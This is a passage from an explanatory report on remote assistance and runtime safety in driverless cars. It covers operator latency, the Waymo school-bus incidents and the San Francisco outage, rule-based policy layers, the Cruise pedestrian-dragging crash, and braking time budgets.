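| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US operators | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas operators | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | None provided | None provided |

Tesla's missing figures matter most, because its operators may drive the car and latency affects driving far more than advice.

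Markey had asked about the time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it, and from the person's input until the vehicle acts. Network latency is only part of that time, since a request sent over a 150-millisecond connection may still wait in a queue for a minute.

No company disclosed how often its operators help. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not material, because the ADS resolves most of them itself. May Mobility argued that companies measure sessions differently, so their figures could mislead. Motional answered in part, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop shows that the car has improved at one task, but not how many remote interactions there are.

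The companies' objection to raw counts is reasonable, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and Waymo's objection does not apply to that figure. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much a company's safety record depends on its remote staff. According to Markey's letter to Waymo, only a few state laws require companies to disclose such information.

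Markey's office also treats the companies' plans for a lost connection as an admission that the vehicles depend on people. That goes too far if the vehicle can always stop safely, because it then needs the operator only to continue its trip, not to avoid a crash. The office's argument is stronger when the vehicle can only stop in a traffic lane.

### Delay in remote driving and in advice

Markey's office cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The table shows how far a vehicle travels in that time.

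| Speed | Distance in 300 ms |
|---|---|
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.3 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.3 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 4.0 m |

A remote driver has to correct the steering continuously while watching delayed video. The car moves again before each correction arrives, so the driver can easily steer too far and then have to steer back. If someone tried to drive over a connection like Motional's, the delays in both directions would add up to 380 milliseconds between an event on the road and the car's response, even if the person reacted instantly. Tesla's speed limit reduces the distance the car covers during the delay, and its software checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands.

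The 300-millisecond figure does not apply to advice for a stopped car, because the car does not drift while it waits and the agent makes a single judgement instead of a stream of corrections. The agent's thinking time also matters much more than network latency. If an agent studies the scene for 5 seconds and latency is 250 milliseconds each way, the car receives an answer based on a picture that is 5.5 seconds old. Moving the agent from the Philippines to the United States would save 0.2 seconds.

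A pedestrian can walk more than 7 metres in 5.5 seconds, so even a correct answer can be out of date, and the car has to check the road again before it moves. A faster connection would hardly help, but latency can still matter if the car keeps moving while it waits, or if a poor connection leaves the agent with a frozen or blurred picture. Markey's office accepts that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

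All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said that its ADS can reject suggestions and that the company tests this function with every software release.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026 that casts doubt on that assurance.

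At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law required drivers to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo taxi approached the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The taxi sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane next to the taxi before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and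 there was no crash.

An ADS can reject an agent's advice when its own sensors contradict it, for example when the agent proposes a path through a cyclist the car can detect. In Austin, the taxi's way past the bus may well have been physically clear, and the danger was that a child might step out. Whether the taxi could legally proceed depended on the bus's signals, which it had asked the agent about. A checker with a correct rule about school buses would also have approved the manoeuvre if it took the agent's "No" as its input. A similar error occurs when a checker relies on the planner's faulty object list, but here the false information came from a person.

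The taxi was also safer before it got the answer, because it had already stopped. Ignoring the agent and waiting for the bus to move would have delayed it by perhaps a minute. The policy layer should determine how much authority an answer has in such a case.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Latency is an unlikely explanation because the agent was in the United States, where Waymo's typical latency is 150 milliseconds, and the taxi had been standing in front of the bus while other cars went by. The agent may have misread the picture or the question, or had a poor view of the signals. Seeing other drivers pass the bus could also have made "No" seem plausible. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

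### Software faults around school buses

Waymo taxis had been passing school buses in Austin for months before this incident. The known cause of the earlier cases was a software fault, which Waymo described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

The taxis have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. After the release, the ADS sometimes classified a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the taxi drove on. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo found the fault in October and installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault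 and reported no collisions. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

The January incident came eight weeks after that correction. In the autumn cases the software wrongly decided to move, but in January the car stopped, asked a remote agent and got a wrong answer. A software correction aimed at the autumn problem would not have prevented this. The agent's error was only part of the cause, because Waymo had also chosen to have the car ask about plainly displayed signals and to let it proceed after a single reply.

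On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the recall fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta public schools recorded six.

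The later incidents could come from the original fault, a new one or agents' mistakes. NHTSA says it will investigate their causes, so its query is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The absence of citations is encouraging, but it depends on whether anyone records the violations. NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

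Phil Koopman, a long-standing researcher on self-driving car safety, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo should have done more while its taxis were still committing violations around school buses. The Austin district asked the company to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman says it could also have put safety drivers in its cars or routed them away from buses. He estimates, from a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that the taxis' record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record violations.

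### Who may answer

No federal standard governs who may work as a remote operator in the United States, so each company sets its own requirements. Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro and Tesla require a US driving licence. Motional does too, except for a few operators whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. Waymo reserves more complex work, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police, for a US team.

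Training and working hours also differ. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. May Mobility's operators work shifts of 7 hours and 45 minutes and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with breaks and three or four days off a week. The companies' letters don't show which arrangement produces fewer wrong answers.

In March 2026 Markey's office said he was preparing a bill to set standards for remote operators' location, latency and qualifications, and require companies to report on their use of these operators. He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. A licence requirement makes sense for questions about traffic law, since rules on school buses vary between countries. But a ban on overseas operators would not have prevented the error in Austin, because the agent was in Michigan. The reporting requirement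 could do more, particularly if it covered how often operators are wrong.

Rules can also set a minimum number of staff. China long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the requirement, according to Human Progress (2026). Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles.

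### How many requests can 70 agents answer?

If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, one agent could answer 120 requests an hour, and 70 agents could answer 8,400. For 3,000 vehicles, that is 2.8 answers per vehicle per hour, or one about every 21 minutes. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty when its fleet reached 4,488 vehicles, the rate would have fallen to 1.9 answers per vehicle per hour.

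Human Progress argues that if 70 agents can cover 3,000 vehicles, the system must be handling the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio rules out people secretly driving all the cars, but it does not show that help is rare. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week, and at 30 seconds per request the agents could have answered 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every three miles. The true number must be lower, since agents are not busy every second and some of them handle collisions, but only Waymo knows how much lower.

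An average also doesn't show the surge in requests when one event affects a whole city. Suppose 1,000 cars send a request at the same moment and all 70 agents are free. The agents answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits about seven minutes.

A longer disruption is worse because each car soon sends another request. If the traffic lights fail across the city and each of the 1,000 cars reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving, the wait for an operator depends on how often the cars request confirmation before crossing.

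| Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Requests per minute if nobody had to queue | Average time until the car gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 30 seconds |
| 30% | 140 | 30 seconds, with no capacity to spare |
| 50% | 222 | 3 minutes |
| 100% | 400 | 5 minutes |

In the last row, each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once every seven minutes, because the agents can answer only 140 requests a minute. The car spends two of those minutes driving to the next signal and the other five waiting. Below 30% the staff can just about keep up, but above it the waits lengthen quickly. A company could operate for years with short waits and then have long ones one afternoon. Real waits could be longer than these, because cars stopped at junctions hold up the traffic behind them, including other robotaxis.

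### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and police had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo's taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, and some blocked one another.

Waymo explained what happened three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The ADS treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and can cross without help, but it sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests for confirmation spiked. A backlog formed, some answers came late, and the waiting taxis added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

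In this account, the software recognised the dark signals and nobody gave a wrong answer, but the confirmation requests still caused trouble. Waymo had introduced them as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked well in smaller outages. The company has not published the number of requests or the length of the waits, so outsiders can't compare them with the calculation above.

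Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have brought down the wireless network, the cars might have rejected every suggestion, or the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's explanation fits the last cause best, although too few agents can cause a backlog even in a well-managed queue.

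Smith also points out that the order of answers matters when robotaxis block one another. If the car at the front of a jam is tenth in the queue, answering the nine behind it first doesn't get any of them moving. A dispatch system would need to track the cars' positions and free the front one first, which it can't do if it treats each car separately.

The jams also raise a question about the vehicles' level of automation. A Level 4 vehicle must perform its own fallback. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that stopping just anywhere would not qualify. A company would then have to show where its vehicles stop when no agent is available.

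Waymo mainly responded by reducing the number of requests. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and it promised to revise its emergency plans with the city. In the illustrative example, going from a request at every signal to one at every tenth would cut the wait from five minutes to 30 seconds without extra staff. However, the software would cross more junctions without checking with an agent. This is reasonable if the ADS handles dark signals well and the agents were nearly always confirming what it already planned to do. Waymo could support that case by publishing how often an agent's answer changed the car's decision.

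## How does a policy layer choose what the vehicle does next?

A policy layer takes the results of other components and uses written rules to select one command from a short list. Unlike a model-based checker, it does not calculate where a path would lead. Its rules cover choices such as when a taxi should request help at a dark traffic signal, which Waymo changed after the San Francisco power cut.

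### A small decision table

The policy layer's inputs usually include flags from perception monitors, the checker's result for the planned path, the car's speed, surrounding traffic, whether the car is inside its ODD, and whether an operator is available. The layer can order the car to continue, slow down, switch to another driving stack (a complete set of driving software), ask a person, pull over or stop in the lane.

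Engineers can write the rules as a decision table. The table below is an invented example for a driverless taxi with a main driving stack and a backup, operating on city streets. Ten times a second, the policy layer checks the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one whose condition is met.

| Rule | Condition | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The checker rejects the paths from both stacks | Stop in the lane |
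| 2 | The checker rejects only the path from the stack that is driving | Switch to the other stack |
| 3 | The taxi is about to leave its ODD and has a safe place to stop | Pull over |
| 4 | An unidentified object has blocked the taxi for 10 seconds and an operator is available | Ask the operator |
| 5 | A perception monitor has raised a flag | Slow to 30 km/h |
| 6 | The taxi is well inside its ODD and no unidentified object is blocking it | Continue |
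| 7 | Anything else | Slow down and pull over at the next safe place |

Suppose the taxi is driving at 50 km/h under its main stack, and a tarpaulin caught on a parked van is hanging into the lane 60 metres ahead.

1. The lidar registers an object where the camera network reports none, and a monitor flags the disagreement. Rule 5 slows the taxi to 30 km/h. From that speed, gentle braking at 3 m/s² would stop it in about 12 metres, compared with 32 metres from 50 km/h.
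2. The main stack relies on the camera and keeps planning a path through the tarpaulin. The checker has its own lidar processing and rejects that path, but accepts one from the backup stack that stops short. Rule 2 switches stacks.
3. The taxi stops. Ten seconds later, rule 4 sends a question to a remote operator, who recognises the tarpaulin and suggests passing it on the left.
4. The backup stack plans that path and the checker accepts it. The taxi drives around the tarpaulin at no more than 30 km/h, the flag clears, and rule 6 lets it continue.

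The order of the rules determines what the vehicle does when signals conflict. If rule 3 came before rule 2, a taxi nearing the edge of its ODD would pull over along a path that the checker had just rejected.

The table's seven yes-or-no inputs give 128 combinations. A program can check that every combination leads to exactly one order, but not that the order is sensible. For example, if no operator is available in step 3, rule 4 does not apply. The flag is still set, so rule 5 tells the taxi to slow to 30 km/h. A stationary taxi already complies, so it may sit behind the tarpaulin for hours.

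### Switching back without flicker

The table also has no rule for returning to the main stack, so after the tarpaulin the taxi would keep using its backup for the rest of the day. Engineers could add a rule that switches back as soon as the checker accepts the main stack's path. But a path close to the checker's limit may pass in one frame and fail in the next. The taxi would then alternate between two plans several times a second and complete neither.

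The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for leaving a cautious mode than for entering it. Suppose a monitor scores how strongly camera and lidar disagree, and the taxi slows when the score is high. Here are eight readings from less than a second of driving.

| Disagreement score | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
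| One threshold, at 0.6 | Normal | Slow | Normal | Slow | Normal | Slow | Normal | Normal |
| Slow above 0.6, normal again below 0.4 | Normal | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Normal |

The single threshold changes the mode six times, while the pair changes it twice. Both slow the taxi at the same moment, so the pair responds to danger just as quickly.

A minimum holding time has a similar effect. For example, Musau and colleagues required 1.5 seconds of safe proposals before their racing car returned to its advanced controller. The drawback is more time in the cautious mode. If the backup stack takes over 12 times an hour and keeps control for at least 30 seconds each time, it drives for at least 10% of the trip. That may be acceptable if the backup drives nearly as well as the main stack, but other drivers will notice if it hesitates at every junction.

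### Nvidia's two driving stacks

Nvidia sells a pair of driving stacks of this kind, but has published little about the rules for choosing between them. A diagram in a product brief for its Halos safety system (Nvidia, 2025) shows an end-to-end model beside a conventional modular stack, with boxes for "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails". The vehicle's controls receive either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". Nvidia describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions in a June 2026 post, and calls the conventional stack "safety-certified" on its product page for the driving software. None of these documents gives a threshold for rejecting a plan or a condition for returning to the end-to-end model.

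The rest comes from speeches and interviews, which don't quite agree. TechInformed reported that the "policy and safety evaluator" Jensen Huang announced in January 2026 is a switch triggered by low confidence. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the evaluator as a separate part of the system, alongside the driving model, the classical software and Halos.

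Two months later Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director of automotive software at Nvidia, described a filter in an interview with DVN (2026), an industry newsletter. The classical stack receives paths it would never have produced itself and checks whether they are safe to drive. Xinzhou Wu, the company's head of automotive, said much the same in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), adding that the check runs inside the car at every frame and already does so in Nvidia's driver-assistance product. Ksenia Se's interview with Nvidia's Ali Kani includes the example of a junction where signs forbid turning right on red. The model may find a gap and plan the turn, but the classical stack blocks it.

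If the model is confidently wrong, a switch that depends on its confidence would leave it in control, while a filter would still test its path. The evaluator could also combine the two, choosing the fallback plan whenever either the confidence or the path fails its test, but Nvidia has not said whether it does. Like any checker, a filter needs its own information about the road. Kani has written that the classical stack provides redundancy in sensing as well as planning, which is encouraging, but he does not explain how separate that stack is from the model.

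Herrtwich estimated in conversation that the filter rejects "perhaps 2 per cent", a figure he expects to fall to 0.2%. He did not say what the percentage refers to. If it means 2% of individual paths, and the model produces ten a second, the filter would reject 12 a minute. Rejections probably come in runs, so there would be fewer switches than rejections, but at that rate the system would still badly need hysteresis. At 0.2%, the filter would reject about one path every 50 seconds.

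In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, these rules operate at Level 2, so the driver remains responsible if they lead to a bad decision. A Level 4 car would not have the driver as a backstop. Nvidia's Level 4 projects in Europe had not reached full commercial service by October 2026, according to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*. Nvidia also has to decide which anomalies justify a fallback. In its safety report, the company says it is exploring the use of learned predictions to separate dangerous anomalies from harmless ones.

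### Choosing a fallback

Any fallback can cause harm of its own, and each depends on some part of the vehicle or its support still working.

| Fallback | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The stack that is driving | Faster traffic behind |
| Switch stacks | The second stack and its perception | A fault that affects both stacks |
| Ask a person | The connection, and a free operator | A long wait or a wrong answer |
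| Pull over | Steering, and perception all around the car | Hitting something beside or under the car |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | A collision from behind, or blocked traffic |

The most cautious option depends on the road, so a policy layer needs more than a rule to always choose it. Stopping in the lane is usually a minor nuisance on a quiet street but can be deadly on a motorway. Pulling over seems better on both roads, but it relies most on the car's perception, which may be what has failed. A car that has lost a side camera may be safer stopping where it is than crossing a cycle lane to reach the kerb.

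The term "minimal risk condition" can obscure this. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Phil Koopman points out that the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible. In the crash he examines, the attempt to reach that condition caused much of the harm.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a junction in San Francisco. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Koopman used an investigation that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

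| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.8 | She enters the taxi's lane |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
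| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find the taxi already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise had programmed its taxis to pull over after a side impact. The rule worked as intended, but the taxi had run over the pedestrian from the front. The software inferred the type of impact from its tracking just before the collision, when the taxi's body was already hiding much of her from the lidar. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, and wrote that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

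The reason for the rule is uncertain. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that it may have been a response to complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, Cruise accepted a rare but severe danger to reduce a common annoyance, possibly without realizing it.

The invented decision table would have done no better. It has no input for a collision, and a lidar checker cannot detect a person beneath the car. Once tracking lost the pedestrian, the table's inputs would show an acceptable path, no flag and nothing in front of the taxi, so the taxi would continue under rule 6. The catch-all in rule 7 would not help, because it covers only combinations of the table's existing inputs.

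A new rule at the top could fix this: if the taxi may have hit a person or an unidentified object, it stays where it is until someone confirms that nobody is under or beside it. The rule needs the words "may have" because one that depended on identifying the type of impact correctly would have failed on the same error. Koopman likewise argues that the car should not have moved without at least an override from remote staff. The Cruise taxi sent a request for help but waited only a twentieth of a second before pulling over. The remote staff had video of the pedestrian on the bonnet within seconds, so a short wait might have been enough.

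Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a pedestrian thrown into another lane is quite foreseeable. The rule about possible contact would have worked whether or not the events were foreseeable, because writing it would not have required anyone to predict what happened with the Nissan.

### A stop that only a person can release

A German research team built a vehicle that cannot restart by itself after an emergency stop. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the design that Aslam's team later tried on a Volkswagen. This version was for a parcel van that drives itself to meet a postal worker between delivery rounds.

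Two monitors feed the policy layer. One uses lidar to check for obstacles in the vehicle's safe zone. The other measures how sharp the camera image is and rejects the image if its sharpness is below a threshold. The policy layer combines their results with requests from a control centre and selects one of five modes.

| Mode | Who is responsible for driving |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | The ADS |
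| Limited autonomous, with a lower speed and a smaller safe zone | The ADS and the remote safety driver together |
| Remote manual | The remote safety driver |
| In-place manual | A driver in the vehicle |
| Emergency stop | The safety driver |

This logic is a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one mode and can make only the mode changes listed in its design. This makes it possible to verify every transfer of responsibility. If either monitor detects a violation, the vehicle brakes and responsibility passes to the safety driver, who must request another mode before the vehicle can move again. This extreme form of hysteresis prevents the vehicle from switching rapidly between stopping and driving.

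In the team's planned delivery round, the van stops three times. It first stops at a narrow stretch of road, where the remote safety driver selects the limited mode and the van moves through slowly with a smaller safe zone. It stops again when children run into the road after a ball, and the safety driver waits until they have gone. It stops a third time because leaves cover the camera, and the safety driver has to ask the postal worker to remove them. Needing a person three times per round would be expensive for a large fleet, and every false alarm would add another intervention.

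Aniculaesei and colleagues tried parts of this round with a model car indoors and with a full-size electric vehicle on a test track in Braunschweig. On the track, they drove the vehicle towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the safe zone until it always stopped at least a metre short. After they filtered out stray lidar points, the vehicle completed several laps without a needless stop. They tested the camera monitor by hanging a cloth over the lens. They report only qualitative results, with no error rates, and none of the obstacles moved. Because they tuned the vehicle on the same kind of test that it then passed, the metre of clearance shows that the design can work at low speed, but not how well it would work on an unfamiliar street.

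### When to ask

A vehicle that needs a person after every stop asks too often for a robotaxi service, so most designs need a threshold. A simple version compares the benefit of an answer with its cost. Let p be the chance that the car's own decision is wrong, q the chance that the operator's answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong decision, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

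(p − q) L > c

Suppose a wrong decision is as bad as 100 minutes of delay, and the car is wrong 3% of the time while operators are wrong 1% of the time. Asking an operator then saves the equivalent of 2 minutes on average, before counting the wait. The car should ask if an answer takes 30 seconds, but not if a queue has pushed the wait to 5 minutes. A fixed threshold ignores the queue, so cars waiting for answers can cause a traffic jam, as in San Francisco. When a mistake could kill someone, the potential harm is so large that the car should wait however long the queue is. But if operators are wrong as often as the car, asking has no benefit, however serious the mistake would be.

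The difficulty is estimating p, since a network's own confidence is a poor guide. Researchers in robotics have trained systems to learn when to ask. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, did this for robot arms that assemble parts and pack coffee pods:

1. A learned model of the arm and its surroundings simulates 200 possible futures, each 10 steps long.
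2. If those futures lie too far from anything in the human demonstrations, the arm asks for help.
3. Otherwise, a classifier estimates how likely the futures are to end in failure. If the average is above 60%, the current state counts as a warning.
4. The arm asks for help if at least five of the last ten states were warnings.

The last step keeps a few scattered false warnings from triggering a request. If each state had an independent 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of five or more in ten would be about one in 16,000. False warnings tend to cluster, so the real benefit is smaller. The step also delays a request until the fifth warning. That delay is acceptable for a robot arm, but a car should begin to slow at the first warning.

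The classifier learned from moments just before a person took over, so the team could collect examples without letting the robot fail. After three rounds of practice, the arm packed coffee pods successfully in 92.5% of attempts, compared with 57.5% for ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method for deciding when to ask. In a gear-assembly task, the figures were 82.9% and 70%. Liu and colleagues kept the number of human interventions the same for both methods, so the gain came from asking at better moments.

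Recordings of drivers taking over could supply similar examples for cars, but a system trained on them would also learn people's mistakes. The drivers on the Swedish test track who watched their car hit an obstacle did not intervene in time, so the system would learn from their recordings to treat the seconds before the crash as safe.

### Who may tell the car to go

Once a person has answered, the policy layer needs a rule for how much the answer can change what the vehicle does. One option is to let the person make the vehicle more cautious immediately, by telling it to slow down or stay put, but to require a checker's confirmation before permission to proceed takes effect. Permission is treated more strictly because wrongly moving can kill someone, whereas a needless stop usually only causes a delay.

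The dependability cage of 2023 lets a remote safety driver release the emergency stop, shrink the safe zone and ask for the monitors to be switched off. Waymo's taxis give people less power, since their software can reject a human agent's advice.

Unequal authority works only if the checker has its own evidence. In Austin, it would have had to detect the school bus's flashing lights or stop arms itself instead of accepting the agent's answer. The person's agreement matters too, because in the Cruise crash a checker with no view beneath the car could easily have approved the path to the kerb. After a possible collision, the car should therefore need agreement from both the checker and the person before it moves.

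"More cautious" also needs a definition. Stopping a car on a railway crossing does not make it safer, so engineers have to list the places where the car should drive to the nearest safe spot before obeying an operator's command to stop.

The rule causes unnecessary delay when the checker is wrong and the operator is right. Suppose the tarpaulin fills the whole lane. The operator can tell that the taxi could push gently through the loose edge, but the checker treats the tarpaulin as solid and rejects every path. The taxi then has to wait for someone to move the tarpaulin.

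Whether that is justified depends on how often the person is right. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such disagreements, each needless wait lasts 20 minutes and one in ten wrong decisions to go injures someone.

| Person is right | Needless waiting | Injuries prevented | Waiting per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 317 hours | 5 | 63 hours |
| 99.9% of the time | 333 hours | 0.1 | 3,330 hours |

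The rule is clearly worth having in the first row, but its value is doubtful in the second, especially if the waiting taxis block ambulances or cause rear-end collisions. The table does not include those risks.

A company could relax the rule by letting an operator override the checker at walking pace, perhaps after a second operator agrees. A car moving at 3 km/h can stop almost at once, so a mistaken override would rarely cause a serious collision. But the override should be unavailable after any possible contact with a person. The Cruise taxi never exceeded 7.7 mph (12 km/h) while it dragged the pedestrian, and a slower car would have injured her too.

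Companies could also record each disagreement between operator and checker and later establish which was right. If operators are nearly always right about loose plastic and almost never right about school buses, engineers can correct how the checker treats plastic and keep its rule for buses.

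## Is there time for each kind of decision?

A policy layer can use a monitor's flag, a checker's result or an operator's answer only if it arrives before the car has to brake. The time available depends on the car's speed and its distance from the hazard. On a city street, it is often about a second.

### The time budget

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, that can brake at 6 m/s². Once the brakes take hold, it stops in 13.9² / (2 × 6), or about 16 metres. Every 100 milliseconds of delay before that adds 1.4 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car can travel 14 metres before it must be braking, which takes one second. Four steps have to fit into that second:

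1. Sensing: a lidar that scans ten times a second can take up to 100 milliseconds to register the pedestrian.
2. Detection: the perception software finds the pedestrian, or a monitor notices that it has not.
3. Decision: a checker, a rule or a person settles that the car should brake.
4. Actuation: the command reaches the brakes and the braking force builds up.

For a hazard at distance D, speed v and braking b, the time available to decide before braking must start is (D − v²/2b) / v. A slower car has more time because it takes longer to cover the distance and needs less room to stop. At 30 km/h, a hazard 30 metres away leaves 2.9 seconds.

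### The fault-tolerant time interval

Functional safety engineering, which deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, has a similar limit. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) explains that the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the system must detect the fault and reach a safe state in less time than this interval.

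*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BMW in which the car has two channels, each with its own sensors, computers, brakes and steering. If one channel fails, the switching logic has 200 milliseconds to activate a working fallback. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time.

A network that overlooks a pedestrian may not have malfunctioned in this sense, since its hardware and code can be running as designed. Engineers can still apply the idea by treating the first wrong output as the fault. In the example, the interval is one second if the hazardous event is the last moment at which braking can prevent the collision. If the event is the impact, the interval is 2.2 seconds, but braking in the last 1.2 seconds would be too late. *Process Improvements* says that engineers usually judge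 subjectively when the hazardous event begins, so two teams could set different deadlines for the same monitor.

### Why the slowest response matters

In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured the time from perception to decision on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving stack. The table applies their measurements to the pedestrian 30 metres away, assuming that the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to take hold.

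| Response | Perception to decision | Outcome at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 522 ms | Stops with 3.9 m to spare |
| Slower than 95% of responses | 789 ms | Stops with 0.2 m to spare |
| Slower than 99% of responses | 1,037 ms | Hits the pedestrian at 22 km/h |
| Slowest measured | 1,418 ms | Hits the pedestrian at 36 km/h |

Judged by its average, this software is fast enough, yet between 1% and 5% of its responses would lead to a collision.

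Slow responses may also be more common when they are most dangerous. *ADPerf* (2025) found that detection takes longer when there are more objects. In one simulated test, Autoware's detection took 128 milliseconds on average and could not keep up with the lidar, so it dropped 6.8% of the frames. A crowded street has more objects to process and more pedestrians who might step out.

Much of the delay comes from passing data between programs, which took 369 of the 522 milliseconds on He and Shi's vehicle. They replaced the usual method with shared memory in the module that locates the car, and calculated that doing so throughout would cut the average total delay to 290 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 3.2 metres less before responding. The order in which tasks run also affects the delay. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that better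 scheduling kept the slowest response in a simulated Autoware benchmark under 25 milliseconds, a 63% improvement on the standard scheduler.

Engineers traditionally work with a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) explains why this is difficult for driving software. Its running time varies with the scene, and its programs compete for memory and graphics processors. A single limit that covers every case is far too pessimistic, but the slowest measured run plus a margin may still be too low.

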